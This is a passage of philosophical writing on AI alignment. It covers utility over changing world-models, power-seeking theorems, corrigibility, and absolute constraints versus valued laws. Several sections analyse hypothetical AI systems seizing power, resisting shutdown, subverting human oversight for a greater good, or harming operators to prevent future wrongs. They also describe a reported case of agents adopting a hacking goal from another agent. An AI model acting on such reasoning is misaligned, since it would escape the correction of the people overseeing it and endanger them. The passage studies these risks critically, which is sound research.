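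Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should compute utility in two steps: infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then evaluate the states in that model. His aim was to stop agents from deceiving themselves. A machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a coin toss might put a picture of a coin in front of the lens. If its utility depends on the modelled coin, it gains nothing from the picture. But the designer has to write the utility function before the machine has learned the model. Hibbard suggests supplying specifications, such as descriptions or images, to match against structures in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

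In one version of his proposal, the machine uses only the most probable model. Each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability. Suppose the machine values equal chances for Ann and Bo, and its first model includes a coin with a 1/2 chance of heads. A rival model takes 20 more bits to describe but predicts every toss from the movement of the tossing arm. Each correct prediction doubles the rival's probability relative to the first model, so the two are equally probable after 20 tosses and the rival is more probable after 21. The machine then switches to the rival, in which Ann's chance is always 0 or 1 and nothing corresponds to "a half chance".

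This change poses less danger to the dose-counter, since both models contain doses. It also poses less danger to a machine that values a toss before every dose. The danger is greatest for a goal that uses a theoretical term such as "chance", because a better theory may not use that term.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that we should not base preferences on complete physical descriptions. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent's utility is a function of worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. On this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

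The third part also implies continuity, because a program can read only finitely many facts about a world before it stops. This excludes some simple preferences. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program that searches for the push will run forever in a world without one.

Demski prefers Jeffrey's theory, which does not require an agent to consider complete worlds. The agent with the button only needs a credence that it will push the button at some point. Suppose this credence starts at 3/4, and a push is half as likely on each day as on the day before. The agent's expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After one day without a push, the credence falls to 3/5 and the expected utility to 2. After two days, the credence is 3/7 and the expected utility is about −1.4. Pushing the button is worth 10 on any day, so the agent pushes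 it immediately.

This works because waiting has no benefit. Demski would like to combine Jeffrey's theory with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. He admits that if waiting had some benefit, an agent of this kind might put off the push forever while still believing that it would stop delaying.

In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that changing theories are a real problem but thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with evidence. In Jeffrey's framework, for example, the law-valuing machine can treat "Ann has a half chance" as a proposition in its own right, without translating it into a statement about particles. But if the new theory reduces the machine's credence in that proposition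 to zero, the machine can no longer rank it.

Kosoy also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute, and doubts that Jeffrey's theory makes them manageable. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the agent will push the button on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. Anyone can simulate the button day by day, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pushed.

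### Valuing what the universe computes

Kosoy's own answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory developed with Alexander Appel. Its agents try to minimize a loss that depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, not on particles, fields or anything else that belongs to one physical theory. Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, as long as it also specifies how physical events relate to the outputs of programs. As in the theory on which Bo considered every credence from 0.3 to 0.7, the agents consider a range of probabilities and judge a policy by the ones under which it does worst.

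To find out whether the universe runs a program, the theory measures how much physical events depend on the program's output. Suppose a program answers yes or no, and a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 (lit) + 0.1 (unlit) = 0.3, so the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way for both answers, there would be no evidence that the universe runs the program.

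An agent that values gliders in the Game of Life can then keep its goal through any change in physics. It counts a stretch of the game as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it, whatever the universe is made of. A machine could similarly value a deterministic law such as R. Law E is harder because Kosoy and Appel leave open how to treat theories that involve chance.

The theory also limits what an agent can value. A more detailed description of physics could always reveal computations that a rougher one missed, so an agent can be sure that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. The loss must therefore never go up when the universe runs more computations, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences in a red room and a green room, having neither must be the worst case and having both the best. More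 generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse.

Most people would disagree, because they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy accepts that this is the strongest objection to the theory and considers several replies. Humans may not be consistent physicalists, the formalism may contain a mistake, or people who seem to prefer death to some kinds of life may not be completely certain that death is the end. The last reply is to accept the strange conclusions. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still knew of no solution without some strange philosophical consequence.

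The principle rules out some natural goals for a law-valuer. For example, an official might prefer having no dispensary to having one that follows R. If a dispensary following R adds to the computations the universe already runs, the principle rules out this preference. The goal that no dispensary anywhere ever skips a toss seems to face the same difficulty, because each skipped toss would add a computation.

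## Would an AI that valued laws be safer than one that valued outcomes?

Developers usually want an AI to be honest. They could build a law-valuer, which wants it to be true that no one deceives anyone, or a rule-follower, which only makes sure that it never deceives anyone itself.

People lie to each other every day, so the law-valuing machine has many lies to prevent. It could prevent more by reading private messages, controlling what newspapers print and punishing liars, so it has a reason to seek power over people. If telling one lie would give it control of a telephone network and let it prevent a thousand others, it should tell the lie. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In the extreme case, it might prefer a world without people, since nobody deceives anyone there.

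The rule against lying gives the other machine no reason to do any of this, because the machine needs no resources to avoid lying and can't lie once it is switched off.

How dangerous an AI that valued laws would be depends on the laws. The worrying ones are regularities in what people do, because a powerful AI could enforce them. For example, it might want lies to be rare, or want them to stop from tomorrow. If it instead wanted it to be true that no one ever deceives anyone, it would have nothing left to protect, because people have already deceived each other. An AI that cared only about the laws of physics, and could not affect them, would be indifferent between all its acts under causal decision theory, so it would be neither dangerous nor useful.

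A rule against lying is not enough to make a machine safe, because it doesn't change the machine's other goals. A machine that never lies could still want to own every factory on Earth and try to get them. A machine can also value both laws and outcomes. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, discusses the philosopher Richard Chappell's argument that if someone thinks killing is wrong but doesn't prefer a world with fewer killings, it is hard to see how the prohibition matters to them. A machine that took its own rule seriously in this way might want everyone else to follow it too.

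### Why so many goals reward power

Machines that value outcomes may also seek power. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as resources and survival, because they help achieve a wide range of final goals. A machine that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to end deception can both use money and computers, and neither is likely to succeed if someone switches it off.

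Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but doesn't think this determines what agents will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument that AI threatens humanity needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what agents will do, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power each gives.

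Thorstad's reply depends on the agent having several values, but a pure law-valuer would have only one. If that value were ending deception, only the lies involved would count against robbing the bank.

### Counting reward functions

The best-known attempt to prove something like Bostrom's thesis is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They study a machine that moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward that depends only on its current state, and follows whatever policy earns the most. They ask which acts are best under most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

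Suppose a machine can shut down permanently, or stay on and settle permanently into one of three routines. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, only these four final states matter. Any four different rewards can be assigned to them in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these assignments and a routine does in the other 18, so staying on is best in three quarters of them.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A free choice among three routines has a power of 3/4, which is the expected value of the highest of three such numbers.

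Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent that cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking harms others. Their theorems assume a finite environment and a perfectly optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removes the assumption of optimality. Its results cover any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

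This reasoning also applies to a machine that values laws, if we count the law as part of the outcome. Suppose a machine can impose law E, law R or strict alternation on a dispensary, and R will remain in force if it shuts down. In two thirds of the possible rankings of the three, R is not the best, so the machine would do better by staying on and imposing the one it ranks first.

### Final states, histories and acts

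The strength of the tendency depends on what the utility function ranks. Suppose a machine presses a red or a blue button once a day. If it presses red on the first day, both buttons stop working for good, although it can still press them. If it presses blue, they keep working. From the second day on, a lamp shows the colour the machine has just pressed if the buttons work, and otherwise stays dark.

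Over three days, the lamp can stay dark or show one of four sequences of red and blue light. If the machine's utility depends on the whole sequence, and we assign five different utilities to these five sequences in every possible way, keeping control is best in four fifths of cases. The table gives the corresponding fraction for other utility functions and for ten days.

| What utility depends on | Share favouring control, 3 days | Share favouring control, 10 days |
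|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Every colour the lamp shows | 4/5 | 512/513 |
| Every button press and every colour | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the machine can make as many different sequences of presses after losing control as after keeping it. There are four of each over three days and 512 of each over ten. Shuffling the utilities therefore favours neither choice.

A law about what happens in the world resembles the middle row, where control matters most. A rule about the machine's own conduct belongs in the last row, where the tendency to keep control disappears. This doesn't show that machines with preferences about their own acts are safe. In the last row, presses count even when they do nothing. If losing control also made it impossible to press the buttons, the figures would be the same as in the middle row. Also, most of the utility functions in the last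 row favour some arbitrary string of presses, so a machine that maximised one would appear to act at random. And a utility function over presses and colours can ignore the presses, so the last row includes every goal in the other two.

A rule such as "never press blue" is safe for a simpler reason. The machine can keep it perfectly by pressing red every day, even though it then has no control over the lamp. The table also leaves out some agents that value laws. Someone who prefers E to R even when the same patients get the same doses cares about what would have happened, and none of these utility functions depends on that.

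Thorstad rejects the whole method of counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the machine has three other routines, the same reasoning implies that it will enter Dreamland for 100 out of every 103 assignments of reward. Developers could then make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible machine would value all 100 states about equally, then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

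Thorstad also doubts that a machine could easily have had its values shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He does not think a slightly different upbringing would have swapped these numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but not his chance of becoming a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

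Thorstad's objection is convincing against claims about most goals. It is less convincing against concerns about a machine that wants no one to deceive anyone, because we can see without counting reward functions that control over people would help that machine.

### Keeping humans in control

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a very capable machine could still let people correct it if its preferences are not only about the future. A machine that cares only about how the world will be in 2050 can value human control today only as a means to that future. Even if it wanted humans to be in control in 2050, it could seize control now and hand it back in 2049.

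Byrnes therefore suggests that the machine judge each plan by how well it achieves an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, and by how well it fits the idea of humans staying in control throughout. A plan to disable the off switch, or to build a successor without one, would fit that idea badly, so the machine would have a reason to reject it.

The preference for continuous human control is a preference about a history, and is closer to valuing a law than to following a rule. A machine with this preference wants humans to stay in control no matter who threatens that, which gives it some reason to seek power. It might want to be able to stop a military coup or a rival machine. But it can't protect human control by taking over, because that would end human control. The law against deception has no such limit, since a machine could rule the world and still keep people from lying. So whether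 a law is safe for a machine to value depends partly on whether the machine would break it by taking power.

The way the machine combines its two judgements also matters. Suppose it scores each plan by the number of paperclips it would make, plus a bonus of 1,000 if humans stay in control. It will then refuse to take over for 900 extra paperclips but agree for 1,100. If taking over would make billions of extra paperclips, the bonus wouldn't stop it.

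Critics reply that capable agents need to plan for outcomes. To invent a technology, a machine has to search for acts that lead to a distant result, and the same search may turn up strange plans that technically leave humans in control. A machine that cares only about results will also tend to achieve more of them than one that holds back, so competition may favour it. Byrnes accepts that this is a drawback, but points out that people care about more than future results and have still invented rocket engines.

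A further objection is that a machine with a rule against killing anyone itself has no obvious reason to build that rule into its replacement, whereas a machine that wants fewer people to die has a strong reason to pass that aim on. A rule is safe because it covers only the machine's own conduct, but this limit also makes the rule easy to lose. A designer could extend the rule to cover what the machine's creations do, but the machine would then need to supervise them, and the rule would start to resemble a law.

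### Absolute constraints

A fixed bonus fails when enough paperclips are at stake, so a designer might want a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for such constraints on safety grounds, whether or not absolutism is the correct moral theory.

His main argument is that constraints protect against mistakes in a machine's values. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the developers would, on reflection, want a machine to kill millions of people, and a one in a thousand chance that the machine will wrongly conclude that it should. If it decides to kill them, the odds are about a thousand to one that it is mistaken, so forbidding the act will almost always improve its behaviour. The same constraint would keep a machine from trying a catastrophic act just to learn what happens.

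Constraints could help even if the machine's values were accurate. It might discover that it could replace humanity with beings who turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently. Developers could try to prevent this by giving the machine a false belief that humans matter more than any number of such beings. But a clever machine might find evidence against the belief or draw bad conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that human DNA is what matters and replace us with creatures that have our DNA but feel nothing. Giving the machine an absolute duty not to destroy humanity would avoid the need for false beliefs.

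Barrington also thinks that absolute duties make it easier to design a machine that accepts shutdown. An ordinary utility maximiser will try to press or disable its shutdown button unless it is exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses it, and this indifference is extremely hard to achieve. A machine with absolute duties can prefer that nobody press the button and still accept shutdown, because it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply.

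His decision model gives each act two scores. Its deontic weight measures how far it upholds the agent's duties, and its value measures how good its results are. The agent calculates the expected deontic weight, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number that depends on the context, and uses expected value only to break ties. Suppose each killing has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.2:

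| Act | Expected deontic weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent risk of killing one person | −0.01 | 0 |
| 15 per cent risk of killing one person | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| 1 per cent risk of killing 1,000 people | −10 | −10 |

The agent may take the risk in the first row for a large enough benefit. If it has a harmless alternative, it may not take the risk in either of the other rows, whatever the benefit. A theory that ignored all probabilities of 1 per cent or less would treat the first and last rows alike. The model also gives sensible results when every option is dangerous. Risks of 40 and 41 per cent both round to −0.4, so the agent may accept the slightly higher one to cure a billion headaches. In a series of risky acts, such as shooting the two skiers, Barrington would have the agent round more finely once it has taken some risk.

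An agent of this kind does not maximise expected utility, as Barrington shows with the case of Ronnie's Revolver. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with a bullet in exactly one chamber. If the bullet is in Chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many deaths. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody's life is at stake.

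Suppose 1,000 people would die. A 1 per cent risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, and pulling the trigger saves about ten lives on average, so Ronnie should pull it. But if he knew the bullet was in Chamber 1, he should not pull, because he would be certain to kill Amber. If he knew it was in another chamber, he should not pull either, because he would frighten her for nothing. These verdicts violate the sure-thing principle, which states that if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact holds, you ought to do it when you are unsure whether the fact holds.

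Barrington replies that Ronnie is not failing by his own standards, because he does not judge acts only by their outcomes. This fairly answers the charge of irrationality, but the example also raises a safety problem. Ronnie should turn down a free look at the revolver, because after looking he would never pull the trigger and so would lose the chance to save ten lives on average. A powerful machine with the same attitude might avoid finding out whether its plans would kill anyone.

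Barrington suggests two ways to train such machines. Developers could base the reward on both the result and the risk the machine took. If a painkiller cures headaches but kills half the patients who take it, the machine would lose reward for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. Alternatively, one module could propose acts while another vetoed those with unacceptable risks. Some writers expect any advanced agent to learn to maximise expected utility because it will otherwise earn less reward. Barrington answers that these machines would never earn more reward by violating a constraint. That is true only if the training signal or the veto is accurate. If the first module earns more reward when its proposals are accepted, it could also learn to propose acts whose dangers the veto misses.

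### When moral rules are dangerous

Barrington's constraints are meant to make a machine safe, but a designer might instead try to teach it ordinary deontological morality and expect that to make it safe. D'Alessandro argues that this could go badly wrong. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. Suppose harms count five times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. The pain then counts for 50, so it is wrong to create such a life even though it contains three times as much pleasure as pain. This is a version of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, whose best-known defender is David Benatar. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, creating the life would be permissible, but D'Alessandro notes that the theory looks more like consequentialism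 as the two come closer to counting equally.

A machine that accepted this argument could leave people alone if its only duty was to create no lives itself. D'Alessandro describes two ways it might threaten them instead. First, its duty might extend to its own future acts. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle the galaxy and bring 10²³ new people into existence. If it wants to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, it has a reason to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now. Second, it might want people in general to avoid the wrong of creating lives, as Chappell's argument suggests. It could then try to persuade humanity to stop having children, and if it was good enough at persuasion, it might succeed without breaking any of its own rules.

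Other forms of deontology have different dangers. On John Taurek's view, the deaths of a million people are no greater harm than the death of one. Some philosophers who find this attractive would choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. In a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, such a lottery would lead to extinction one time in three.

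D'Alessandro doubts that designers can remove these dangers simply by adding absolute constraints to a moral theory. If the theory gives a machine a duty it can fulfil only by promoting anti-natalism, and a safety rule forbids this, it is unclear what the machine should do. A simple risk threshold also doesn't rank forbidden acts by how bad they are. Barrington's model answers both problems by letting constraints take priority over everything else while still giving forbidden acts different weights. A thousand deaths count for −1,000 and the extinction of humanity for about −8 billion, so a machine that had to choose between them would cause the thousand deaths.

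D'Alessandro's point about future acts is harder to answer. Suppose a machine expects its operators to make it kill 1,000 people next year, and it can prevent this only by killing one operator today. If all the killings the machine ever commits carry deontic weight, it should kill the operator. To avoid this, a designer has to count only the killing in the present act. A rule-follower that tries to protect a regularity in its lifelong behavior has some of the same reasons to seek power as an agent that values laws.

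The wording of a constraint also matters. A ban on killing does not cover persuasion or sterilisation, and Barrington himself warns that a machine might respond to such a ban by making people so miserable that they kill themselves.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives its AI model Claude both goals and limits. It asks Claude to be helpful and honest and to care about the world. Concern for the world is closer to a goal than to a limit, because a model could act on it in any situation and at any scale. The constitution also contains hard constraints, including that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. This constraint limits what Claude may do but does not ask it to prevent attacks by other people. The constitution's first core value, being "broadly safe", is also mainly a limit, which Lawfare summarises as not undermining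 appropriate human oversight of AI.

Anthropic says it generally prefers judgement to rules because rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. It keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, partly because they make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. Predictability and ease of testing are good reasons to limit a model's conduct in particular. A tester can check whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, but it is much harder to check what a model would do to rid the world of weapons.

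A comment on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* reports a worry that a model with long-term goals may conclude that it should subvert human oversight for the greater good, even if it also has hard constraints. The commenter knew some people who preferred OpenAI's strategy, which the comment describes as simply making models obey orders. A model that only followed its current instructions would not be pursuing a greater good, so it would not have this reason to subvert oversight.

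The safety of an obedient AI, however, depends on who gives the orders. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not a person. A reliable limit on hacking would have protected the site no matter who gave the instructions.

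### Limits and goals in trained models

A developer who asks for a limit may still get a machine that has a goal. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and in new environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. Elsewhere, it chopped them down as fast as it could until none were left.

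Something similar could happen with honesty. During training, a machine that follows a rule against lying and a machine that wants lies to be rare would both give honest answers, as long as neither could affect what anyone else said. They would earn the same reward, so training would not favour either. The difference would appear only when the machine had influence over other people. Levine writes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective goals from its training would be an important advance.

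Thorstad is more optimistic about language models, since they learn from text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it rejected the idea and explained why. It gave a similar refusal when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. These answers are evidence that the model understood what people wanted, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent. They also don't show whether it treats its principles as limits or as goals.

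A test could use an offer like the one the official made to the pharmacist, in which the machine can prevent ten lies by telling one. A rule-follower will refuse, but a law-valuer might refuse too if it doubts that the offer is genuine. As Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. Researchers could learn more by varying the number of lies the machine can prevent. A law-valuer that gave the offer a 5 per cent chance of being genuine would refuse to lie to prevent ten other lies, but would agree to lie to prevent more than twenty. If a machine refused however many lies it could prevent, that would be good evidence of a limit, unless it also found larger offers harder to believe.
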